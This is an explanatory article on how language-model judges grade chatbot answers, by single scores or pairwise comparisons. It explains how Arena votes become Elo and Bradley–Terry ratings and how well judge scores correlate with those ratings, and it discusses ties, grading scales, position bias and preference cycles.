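# Pairwise and Single-Score Grading by Language Models, and How Well the Scores Track Arena Ratings

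## What are judge models and arena ratings, and how are they compared?

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. Developers use one where a question has no single right answer. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but this doesn't work for essays, because two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence, and a bad one can contain every expected keyword. In *Chatbot Arena*, the announcement of a public contest between chatbots, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) gave this difficulty as the reason evaluators typically end up asking people to compare answers.

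Human grading is slow and expensive. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the arena had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024, roughly 8,000 per model, and that the whole site received one to two thousand a day. A developer who wants to test a new version every week can't wait for 8,000 votes. A judge model needs no human voters, and Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of grading one model on their 500 test prompts at about 20 dollars.

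A judge model's cheap grades are useful only if they resemble the grades people would give. To test this, researchers usually score a set of models with the judge and calculate how closely those scores match the models' arena ratings, which come from public votes.

### One essay, two formats

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes its test prompts from logs of real conversations with chatbots. One user wanted an essay of more than 1,200 words on what the G20 summit does for the global economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people in shaping the future. The essay had to sound beautiful and poetic, use a lot of data and include some ancient Indian history.

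There are two common ways for a judge model to grade the result. In single-score grading, also called pointwise or absolute scoring, the judge receives the request and one essay and returns a number. The WildBench judge, GPT-4-Turbo, used a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 or 6 means a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or missing information. The evaluated model's score is its average grade over all prompts.

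In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two essays on the same request and picks the better one. Some judges also rate how much better it is. The WildBench judge, for example, chose among five verdicts, from "much better" through a tie to "much worse". The second essay usually comes from an anchor (often called the baseline), a fixed model that the benchmark compares all others against. Comparing every pair of twenty models takes 190 comparisons per prompt, while comparing each model with one outside anchor takes 20.

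A grade of 6 describes an essay's quality, but its meaning depends on how the judge interprets the scale. A pairwise verdict needs no scale, but it doesn't show whether either essay was good, because an essay can win just by being better than a poor one. Lin and colleagues note that pairwise judging also tends to cost more.

Either format can include a checklist, a short list of questions written for one prompt. For the G20 essay, one question is whether the text exceeds 1,200 words, and another is whether it contains the ancient Indian references. The judge goes through the checklist before giving its grade or verdict.

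### How an arena vote works

The human ratings in this comparison come from Chatbot Arena, a website that the research collective LMSYS opened in the spring of 2023. Its basic procedure has changed little since. A visitor types a question of their own, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes.

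Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons over absolute scores because thousands of visitors will never share a grading rubric, but each can say which of two answers they prefer. To keep the vote blind, they filtered out conversations that mention a model's name or its maker. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't count towards the public rankings. The platform collects more votes on pairs of models with similar strength, where the outcome is least certain and another vote adds the most information.

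A judge benchmark gives every model the same prompts, whereas each arena visitor supplies a new one. Two models that are never paired in the arena have therefore probably never answered the same question, and only a statistical model can put them on one scale.

The kind of vote has also changed slightly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into blind battles in March 2026 and began counting those votes on 12 May. These battles start mid-conversation, tend to involve longer and harder prompts, and never produce a tie, because Arena discards cases in which the user skips the vote.

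Chatbot Arena, LMArena and Arena are the same platform. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave the project its own address, lmarena.ai, and the project became LMArena. In January 2026 it dropped the "LM", saying the platform had outgrown it. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals started on 30 July 2026. They rank models automatically, using reward models (models that predict which answer people would prefer) based on millions of users' choices. Here, "arena rating" still means a rating computed from the human votes themselves.

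### From votes to ratings

The arena's founders first borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each player has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the time. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a leaderboard update from December of that year, lists GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude-2.1 at 1118. This 99-point gap implies that voters would choose Claude-2.1 in more than a third of decisive votes between the two.

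Classic Elo updates ratings after every game. A player's new rating is the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the expected result, and K sets the size of the change. With K at 10, a model with a 64% expected chance of winning gains 3.6 points from a win and loses 6.4 from a defeat. Recent games therefore count more than old ones, which is by design in chess, since players improve and decline.

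A language model with fixed weights does neither. A vote from last month says as much about it as a vote from this morning, and a rating that depends on the order of the votes picks up noise for no benefit. LMSYS did see considerable variability in the early ratings. For a time the team dealt with it by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and computing Elo scores for each. Then it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every competitor one constant strength, written ξ:

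$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

This is the same curve as Elo's in different units, and multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Elo points. Elo updates ratings after each vote, while the Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once to find the strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. With just two models, if A won 64 of 100 votes, the gap in strength is ln(64/36), which is about 0.575, or 100 points. The LMSYS version counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

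The fit also predicts results for pairs of models that were never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A beats C 76% of the time. This assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength, which fails if a model excels at code but does poorly at poetry, because its chance of winning then depends on what users ask. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with suitable standard errors, the fitted strengths still behave well in large samples when the assumption fails. The strengths then describe average performance over the arena's particular mix of models and prompts.

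Arena ratings also assume that a model's strength stays constant, but companies change the models behind their public services, sometimes without notice. LMSYS therefore separated the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The older version was rated 1201 and the newer 1152, which gives the older one an expected win rate of 57% against the newer. It remained unclear whether the newer version was really worse, because the two had faced partly different opponents and perhaps different voters. Comparing judge scores with arena ratings requires, at a minimum, that both refer to the same dated version.

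Only the differences between arena ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so the overall level is set by convention. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial, reproduces the arena's code with its starting value of 1,000. Many papers still call the ratings "Elo", although they have come from a Bradley–Terry fit since the end of 2023.

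Voters tend to like long, well-formatted answers, so a model can gain rating points that way without being more correct or more helpful. Style control means estimating the ratings while holding answer length and formatting equal. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang do this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by adding four terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, one each for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. The fit then attributes part of each win to style and the rest to the model. They measure differences in relative terms, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40.

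Adjusting for style can nearly erase a lead. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small arena of the same design for ten models that AI agents had trained, with NVIDIA's own version of the model as a reference. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161 in the plain ratings, but by only 1,095 to 1,094 with style control. The adjustment may overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as a worked explanation. Arena has shown the style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, so two studies that both compare a judge with "the arena rating" may be using different ratings.

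### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on judge models involves four benchmarks, each a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of judging the answers.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Source of prompts | Judging format | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Written by hand | Single score | None |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Several existing datasets for training and testing assistants | Pairwise | One model |
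| Arena-Hard | 500 | Chatbot Arena users | Pairwise | One model, such as GPT-4-0314 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | Logs of real chats (WildChat) | Single score and pairwise, both with checklists | Three models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude-3-Haiku, Llama-2-70B-chat |

The prompts differ at least as much as the formats do. AlpacaEval includes questions as simple as what the capital of Australia is, and more than 20 requests for recipes. Arena-Hard is much harder. To build it, Li and colleagues started from 200,000 arena prompts, had a language model rate each for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept only prompts from the better-rated topics. Lin and colleagues found that over 57% of the remaining prompts were about coding and debugging. They also selected their own prompts for difficulty, but tried to preserve the mix of tasks in the chats they drew from.

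The judging format is only one possible reason that one benchmark tracks arena ratings better than another. The source of the prompts could also matter. Arena-Hard, for example, takes its prompts from the same site whose ratings it is meant to predict.

All four date from 2023 and 2024, but the later two, Arena-Hard and WildBench, are still in use. Huang and colleagues ran updated versions of both in October 2026.

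### Correlation and agreement

Papers measure how closely judge scores match arena ratings with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Three coefficients are common, and they can give quite different impressions of the same data.

| Model | Arena rating | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,250 | 8.0 |
| Q | 1,200 | 8.5 |
| R | 1,150 | 7.0 |
| S | 1,000 | 4.5 |

The judge has the top two models the wrong way round and everything else in order.

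**Pearson's r** measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The calculation multiplies each model's difference from the average arena rating (1,150) by its difference from the average judge score (7). These products add up to 550. The squared differences add up to 35,000 for the ratings and 9.5 for the scores, so r = 550 / √(35,000 × 9.5) ≈ 550 / 577 ≈ 0.95.

**Spearman's rho** ignores the sizes of the gaps and uses only ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, then without ties

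$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

P and Q are each one rank off, so the squared differences add up to 2, and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

**Kendall's tau** is the number of model pairs that the judge and the arena put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models form six pairs. The judge orders five of them as the arena does and reverses one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau is the easiest of the three to interpret because (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order, here five in six.

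Both 0.95 and 0.67 describe the same judge. Pearson's r is high here largely because model S is far behind on both the judge's scores and the arena ratings, and a single outlier can raise r. Without S it falls to 0.65. Spearman and Kendall correlations also differ in real data. For the same 20 models, Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.93 between Arena-Hard and the arena, and a Kendall correlation of 0.80. They also object that rank measures are coarse, because a benchmark that gives the better model a 60% chance of winning and one that gives it 90% produce the same ranking and therefore the same Spearman correlation.

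All three coefficients compare models, whereas agreement is the share of individual comparisons on which the judge and a human choose the same answer. A high coefficient does not guarantee high agreement, nor does high agreement guarantee a high coefficient.

A judge can rank two models correctly and match their win rate exactly, yet agree with voters on individual prompts only slightly more often than a coin flip would. If model P leads model R by 100 points, people prefer P's answer about 64% of the time. Suppose a judge also prefers P on 64% of prompts, but its choice on each prompt is independent of people's choice. The judge and voters then both pick P on 0.64 × 0.64 of the prompts and both pick R on 0.36 × 0.36, so they agree on about 54%.

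A judge can also agree with most human verdicts and still rank two models in the wrong order. P leads Q by 50 points, which means it wins about 57 of every 100 human verdicts. If a second judge copies 90 of those verdicts and switches the other ten from P to Q, it agrees with the humans 90% of the time, but Q now wins by 53 to 47. Averaging over hundreds of prompts tends to cancel scattered errors, but not errors that all favour the same model, however few there are.

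A correlation also comes with an uncertainty that depends on the number of models, and this number is often small. The statistician Ronald Fisher's standard method first stretches the scale, because r cannot exceed 1 and its errors are lopsided near that limit:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below z to 1.96 above it, and the inverse formula converts both ends back into correlations. In the example, r = 0.95 gives z = 1.87, and with n = 4 the standard error is 1. The interval for r is therefore −0.09 to 0.999, so four models give almost no information about the true correlation. With 20 models, the same correlation would give an interval of 0.88 to 0.98.

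The n in this formula is the number of models, so grading ten thousand more prompts makes each model's score more precise but does not increase n. The formula assumes Pearson's r and independent draws from a roughly bell-shaped population, and it is only an approximation for Spearman's rho. Models on a leaderboard fit the assumption of independent draws badly, because many are related models from the same company and researchers choose which ones to include.

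## How does a judge score a single answer?

Lin and colleagues published the full prompt for WB-Score, WildBench's single-score metric. The judge receives any earlier conversation, the user's latest request, the checklist for that request and one model's answer. The prompt instructs the judge to use the checklist as a guide but not to limit itself to those items. A G20 essay that meets every item can therefore still lose points for another flaw, such as invented statistics.

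The judge first writes an analysis of the answer, then sums it up as strengths and weaknesses, and gives its score only at the end. The prompt divides the ten-point scale into five bands:

| Score | Meaning | Value on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Very poor, makes no sense | −80 to −60 |
| 3–4 | Poor, no meaningful help with the problem | −40 to −20 |
| 5–6 | Fair, but with problems such as factual errors | 0 to 20 |
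| 7–8 | Good, but could be better | 40 to 60 |
| 9–10 | Perfect | 80 to 100 |

The leaderboard values come from a rescaling. Lin and colleagues regard a 5 as borderline acceptable, so they make it the zero point:

$$S' = (S - 5) \times 2$$

This formula turns a grade of 10 into a score of 10, but the published table shows scores multiplied by ten, so GPT-4o is listed at 65.3 instead of 6.53. Dividing 65.3 by 20 and adding 5 gives GPT-4o's average grade, about 8.27.

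Lin and colleagues say the rescaling helps to differentiate models that can solve the tasks. It makes the gaps look bigger but adds no information. Subtracting 5 from every score also lowers the average by 5, so each model's distance from the average stays the same. Multiplying by 20 stretches these distances equally, and the factor cancels out of Pearson's r. The order of the models doesn't change, so Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are also unaffected.

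The rescaling does change how large the differences between models look. GPT-4o's average grade is 8.27 and that of Gemma-2B-it, a small open model, is 5.31, but their rescaled scores are 65.3 and 6.2, which makes GPT-4o look ten times as good. GPT-4-Turbo scores 64.7, and the 0.6 gap between it and GPT-4o is a difference of 0.03 points in average grade, or one extra point on about 31 of the 1,024 answers.

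### Ties

A judge that can give only ten grades will often give two answers the same grade, even if one is better. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took 5,000 prompts with two answers each, one of which GPT-4 had preferred, and had 12 judge models grade every answer on its own, without a checklist or reference answer.

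On a five-point scale, a Llama 3 judge with 70 billion parameters gave the preferred answer the higher grade in 50.1% of pairs and the lower grade in 7.4%, and tied the two in the other 42.5%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%. Most of the broken ties favored the preferred answer, which got the higher grade in 61.2% of pairs and the lower grade in 11.7%.

A ten-point scale doesn't help much if the judge uses only three of the points. Qwen2.5 70B, another of the 12 judges, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues think this is because most answers look strong when the judge sees them alone. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, graded its own answers to 2,284 prompts from 0 to 5 and also gave mostly high scores, with 79% of the answers getting a 5. Some of these top marks were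 surely deserved, since many of the prompts were maths and science problems with a correct solution. But on the 500 open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard, the average was 97.4% of the maximum, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

Ties are most harmful when the task is to pick the better of two answers to one prompt. A benchmark can still distinguish two models that tie on 900 of 1,024 prompts, because the other 124 will usually give them different averages. But the 900 ties contribute nothing to that difference, so the benchmark is effectively much smaller than 1,024 prompts.

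### What does a 7 mean?

WildBench's description of a 7, good but could be better, is broad enough to fit nearly any essay. A 7 for a recipe may also not mean the same quality as a 7 for a computer program. This matters less for ranking models when one judge grades all of them on the same prompts. If the judge is a point too harsh on poetry, every model loses that point. It becomes a problem when comparing grades from different scales, judges or versions of a judge.

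Kim and colleagues tried 13 grading scales, keeping the answers, the judge and the rest of the prompt fixed, and converted every grade to a percentage of its range. On 256 WildBench prompts, the same answers averaged 85.3% with a scale from 0 to 5, 81.9% with 0 to 10, and 76.0% with a deliberately odd scale from 0.74 to 1.48. The judge seems biased toward certain numbers. When the range ran from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0, or 80% of the way up the range, in 58.5% of cases.

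The choice of scale affected the ranking much less than the grades. Kim and colleagues also graded eight models on Arena-Hard with six of the scales, and all six gave the same order, although the odd scale lowered the average by 9.8 points. Several of the weaker models lost more than the stronger ones. The change of scale was therefore not a linear rescaling, and it could alter Pearson's r even where the rank correlations stay the same. Eight models is a small test, and closely matched models would be easier to reorder.

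The scale may also affect how closely a judge's grades match human grades. According to *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), they match best on a scale from 0 to 5, so the scale that produces the fewest ties isn't necessarily the one that produces the closest match.

Differences between judges can be larger still. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Yet all 12 correlated about equally well with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, so judges with similar correlations can still give very different scores.

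Replacing a judge with its successor can cause a similar jump. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and the average grade moved in all five, by up to 133 points. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable to Sunkavalli halfway through the study. A leaderboard that loses its judge can't grade new models the way it graded earlier ones, so it has to grade all the stored answers again with a new judge.

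Regrading works only if the new judge still tells answers apart. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models graded the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, mostly because of an overall shift that a correction can repair. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same grade, which left 86% of pairs tied. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for clean ones, so only the step from the comments to a number had failed. Rewording the prompt brought back some of the spread, and the same model graded code reviews normally. The sizes of these shifts may not carry over to WildBench, which uses chat answers rather than research proposals or school essays. But a cheap check of the new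 judge on a few hundred stored answers would catch a failure like Mistral's.

### Using the judge's probabilities

The judge's token probabilities contain some of the information that a tie hides. Before a language model writes a grade, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, including each possible grade. The usual procedure keeps only the most likely grade, the mode, and discards the probabilities.

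Suppose two essays both get an 8. For essay A, the judge's probabilities are 10% for a 7, 60% for an 8 and 30% for a 9. For essay B they are 35%, 55% and 10%. The expected score weights each grade s by its probability p(s):

$$E[S] = \sum_{s=1}^{10} s \, p(s)$$

Essay A's expected score is 0.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 8.2 and essay B's is 2.45 + 4.4 + 0.9 = 7.75, so A ranks higher. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a formal proof that two answers can have the same mode but different expected scores. The expected score can also lose information, because an 8 given with certainty and an even split between 7 and 9 both average 8.

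Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether using this extra detail makes judges more accurate. They used four judges and two collections of answer pairs for which people had decided which answer was better. A judge earned one point for ranking a pair correctly and half a point for a tie. Across single-score and pairwise prompts, the mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges gave single scores from 1 to 9 without a written explanation, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench, the larger collection, from 84.0% to 88.0%. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from 72.2% to 79.3%.

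Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean grade was higher for the better answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as 50%, so using the mean added 22 points on those pairs, or 3.7 points overall. A finer scale did not reduce the ties, which rose slightly to 20% of pairs when GPT-4o had 99 grades to choose from instead of 9.

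Wang and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge explains its reasoning before it gives a grade, as it does in WB-Score. With the mean, judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 79.3% to 72.7% on RewardBench when it explained its reasoning first. Once a judge has written that an essay is good but thin on data, the grade largely follows from that sentence, and the probabilities concentrate on one number. For GPT-4o, the explanation cut the average spread of the probabilities by more than half.

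The explanation hurt GPT-4o's results only slightly (87.4% with it, 88.0% without), and it helped a little when Wang and colleagues used only the most likely grade (85.1% with it, 84.0% without). This second setting is closest to WB-Score, where the judge also writes an analysis and the printed grade is used. The result is therefore not a strong argument against WildBench's prompt, especially since an explanation also lets a person check the grade. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per format, without checklists, and all four judges date from 2024. Newer models that reason at length before every answer may behave differently.

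Expected scores also need a judge whose probabilities are accessible and sensible. Girrbach and colleagues found that using expected scores raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points, but the method failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained for judging, because it didn't follow the instruction to output only a grade. Where the probabilities are hidden, a developer can sample several grades for the same answer and average them. At a moderately random setting, even the most consistent judges in Girrbach and colleagues' test gave their most frequent grade only 70% to 80% of the time.

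### The order of the grades

Position bias can affect single-score grading as well as pairwise comparison, where it is best known and where a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. A single-score prompt that lists and describes the possible grades is a multiple-choice question, and a judge can favour a grade because of its place in the list.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges with a list of five grades, each with a description. Each judge graded every answer ten times, with the list reordered so that each grade appeared exactly twice in each position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while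 the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. On the chat answers of MT-Bench, the biases were weaker but mostly in the same directions.

WB-Score lists its bands from worst to best, so a judge like Gemma would tend to grade too generously and one like GPT-OSS-20B too harshly. Much of that error would affect all the graded models similarly, but the order of the bands can still change which answer wins on a given prompt. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt, once using the usual order and once using the average over the ten reordered lists, and the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias isn't the only cause, since GPT-OSS-120B has little of it and still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Many of the four answers were probably so close that any small change to the judge's prompt could swap them.

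Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale cut the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders also helped. Using three orders gave 70% of the gain in correlation with human grades that ten orders gave, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of that gain.

### Cost

WB-Score calls the judge once per answer, or 1,024 times per model. Lin and colleagues put this at about 10 minutes and 5 dollars in 2024, or about half a cent per answer. Their pairwise metric costs three to four times as much, mainly because it uses three anchors. With one anchor and one call per prompt, the only extra cost would be for the judge to read a second answer. Whether pairwise verdicts are worth even that cost depends on how well both formats perform on the same answers.

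The remedies for single-score grading differ in how many calls they need. Grading every answer under three orders triples the number of calls, which makes WB-Score nearly as expensive as WildBench's pairwise metric. The expected score needs no extra calls where the probabilities are accessible, because the judge already calculates them.

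## How does a judge compare two answers, and how do verdicts become a ranking?

WildBench's pairwise metric, WB-Reward, uses nearly the same prompt as WB-Score, but the judge receives two answers, labeled A and B. After a written analysis, it gives one of the five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The prompt instructs it to call answers equal only sparingly. Lin and colleagues then convert each verdict into a reward for the tested model. Here is how that might look for ten prompts:

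| Tested model's answer, compared with the anchor's | Prompts | Reward each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Slightly better | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly worse | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Much worse | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.5, an average of 0.05 per prompt. The leaderboard multiplies the average by 100, so the model scores 5, just above the anchor's level of 0.

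If only the number of wins and losses counted, the tested model would have lost by five prompts to four. Grading reverses the result because the model's wins were bigger than its losses. But this depends on counting one big win as much as two slight ones. If a slight win or loss counted 0.7 instead of 0.5, the total would be −0.1 and the anchor would be ahead.

A model's final score on WildBench is the average of its scores against three anchor models. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo, 46.3 against Claude-3-Haiku and 59.3 against Llama-2-70B-chat, for an average of 35.7.

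### Judging both orders

The simplest test for position bias is to swap the two answers and ask the judge again. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,120 pairs and three small judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama-3-8B on 76%. A judge that picked at random between win, tie and loss would be inconsistent two-thirds of the time, so the Llama judge must have strongly favored one position.

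Larger judges do better, but they still struggle with similar answers. When all the answers to a question came from the same model, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Some of these inconsistencies may be random, since a judge can also change its verdict when the order of the answers stays the same.

Judges can share a bias but differ in its strength. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on news summaries and counted the cases where a judge chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such cases, GPT-4o-mini in 91% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 64%. A correction strong enough for Claude Haiku would therefore be too strong for DeepSeek.

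The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the benchmark can record a tie. If the judge's probabilities are available, it can average them instead, as Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{AB} + (1 - p_{BA})\big)$$

Here p_AB is the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and p_BA is the probability that it prefers B when B comes first. If these are 80% and 60%, the average preference for A is (0.8 + 0.4)/2, or 60%. Averaging cancels out the preference for the first position and leaves a mild preference for A.

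Another remedy is to judge each pair once, in random order, which takes half as many judgments as judging both orders. This favors neither model on average, but the bias still shrinks the measured gap between them. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality on 30% of prompts and judges fairly on the rest. A model that would win 70% of the time under a fair judge will win 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%, or 64%. Judging both orders gives the same 64% on average, because the biased prompts become ties worth half a win each. It removes the noise from choosing the order at random, but it still doesn't show which answer is better on the biased prompts.

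Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of position bias in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, two answers at a time. On more than 96% of the prompts, swapping the order of the answers changed which one it preferred in at least one of the three comparisons. After averaging over both orders, most of its preferences were close to 50%, meaning it favored neither answer by much.

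### How many comparisons?

Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons per prompt. For 20 models and 500 prompts, that is 95,000 calls to the judge. Comparing each model only with one anchor from outside the group takes 10,000 calls, the same number as single-score grading.

| Method, with 20 models and 500 prompts | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders | Calls to add a 21st model, one order |
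|---|---|---|---|
| One outside anchor | 10,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| SWIM tournament | 32,500 | 65,000 | 2,500 |
| All pairs | 95,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |

Xu and colleagues designed the SWIM tournament as a compromise. It first compares a new model with a random opponent from the existing ranking. It then estimates the new model's strength from the result, picks the remaining opponent closest in strength, and repeats this for about log₂ n opponents in total. Most comparisons are therefore between similar models, whose order is hardest to determine. In the researchers' tests, SWIM rankings matched arena rankings almost exactly as well as rankings from all pairs did.

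### From verdicts to strengths

With one anchor, the simplest summary is the win rate, which counts each tie as half a win. The model in the ten-prompt example has four wins and one tie, so its win rate is 45%. Like a share of arena votes, a win rate corresponds to a gap in Bradley–Terry strength between the model and the anchor. A win rate of 60% is a lead of 70 points on the Elo scale, and 75% is a lead of 191 points. This conversion changes the spacing between models but never their order, because a higher win rate always gives a higher strength.

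Comparing every pair of 20 models gives each model 19 win rates, and the Bradley–Terry fit combines them into one strength. If every pair meets equally often, ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by average win rate. The fit is more useful when the schedule is uneven, as in the arena or a SWIM tournament, because it accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

The extra comparisons seem to help only a little. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using AlpacaEval's prompts and compared the results with arena ratings, after adjusting the judge's preferences for answer length. Kendall's tau was 0.821 with AlpacaEval's single anchor and 0.863 with all pairs. This means the single anchor put 173 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as the arena, and the full tournament 177. The tournament needed about ten times as many comparisons to match the arena on four more pairs,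 and with only 20 models, that difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

They also tested how much is lost by converting graded preferences into wins and losses, which counts a 51% preference the same as a 99% one. Without the length correction, using the probabilities directly put 160 of the 190 pairs in the arena's order. Counting every preference above 50% as a full win gave 158, and treating preferences between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties gave 159. Most of the lost detail apparently averages out over 805 prompts.

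Keeping the probabilities can make a ranking worse. Qian and colleagues had eight small open models compare 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, then correlated the resulting rankings with human scores. For six of the eight judges, plain wins and losses gave a higher overall correlation than probabilities did. But when they combined all eight judges, probabilities did better, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.494, compared with 0.473 for wins and losses. They explain that one judge's probabilities can be inconsistent with each other, and an overconfident 95% then distorts the fit more than a simple win would. These errors partly cancel when the judges are combined.

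A probability of 55% describes how sure the judge is, while a WildBench grade of "slightly better" describes the size of the difference. For example, a judge can be certain that one essay is slightly better than another.

### Preference cycles

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three verdicts, and a Bradley–Terry fit to this cycle alone gives the three answers equal strength. Cycles also occur by chance. If a judge tossed a coin for each comparison, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

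Real judges produce far fewer inconsistent orderings. In a test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo compared three closely matched models, and its preferences failed to form a consistent order on 68 of 805 prompts. Many of these involved ties, such as A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. Excluding ties leaves 23 prompts, or 2.9%. When the three models clearly differed in strength, there were only two such prompts.

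Position bias seems to be the main cause of the inconsistency. On 217 prompts, the judge's preferences for all three pairs stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and they were inconsistent on only one of those prompts. They were inconsistent on 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's own reasoning can also be circular, but only one prompt supports that claim for these three models. Having the judge explain its reasoning first raised the number of prompts unaffected by order from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of inconsistent ones from 68 to 153.

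*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains how circular preferences can come from mixing several orderings that each make sense, and not only from random mistakes. Suppose a judge ranks A over B over C when it prioritizes accuracy, B over C over A when it prioritizes style, and C over A over B when it prioritizes detail. If each ordering is equally common, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

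*TrustJudge* reports much higher violation rates, partly because it counts violations per set of five answers. GPT-4o's verdicts contained at least one violation in 24.3% of sets, and Llama-3.1-70B's in 15.2%. Each set contains ten triples, and one bad triple is enough to count the whole set, so the share of bad triples for Llama could be as low as 1.5%. Most of the violations came from ties that didn't carry over. Some of these may be reasonable, because a judge that ignores small differences can find A equal to B and B equal to C, yet find A better than C.

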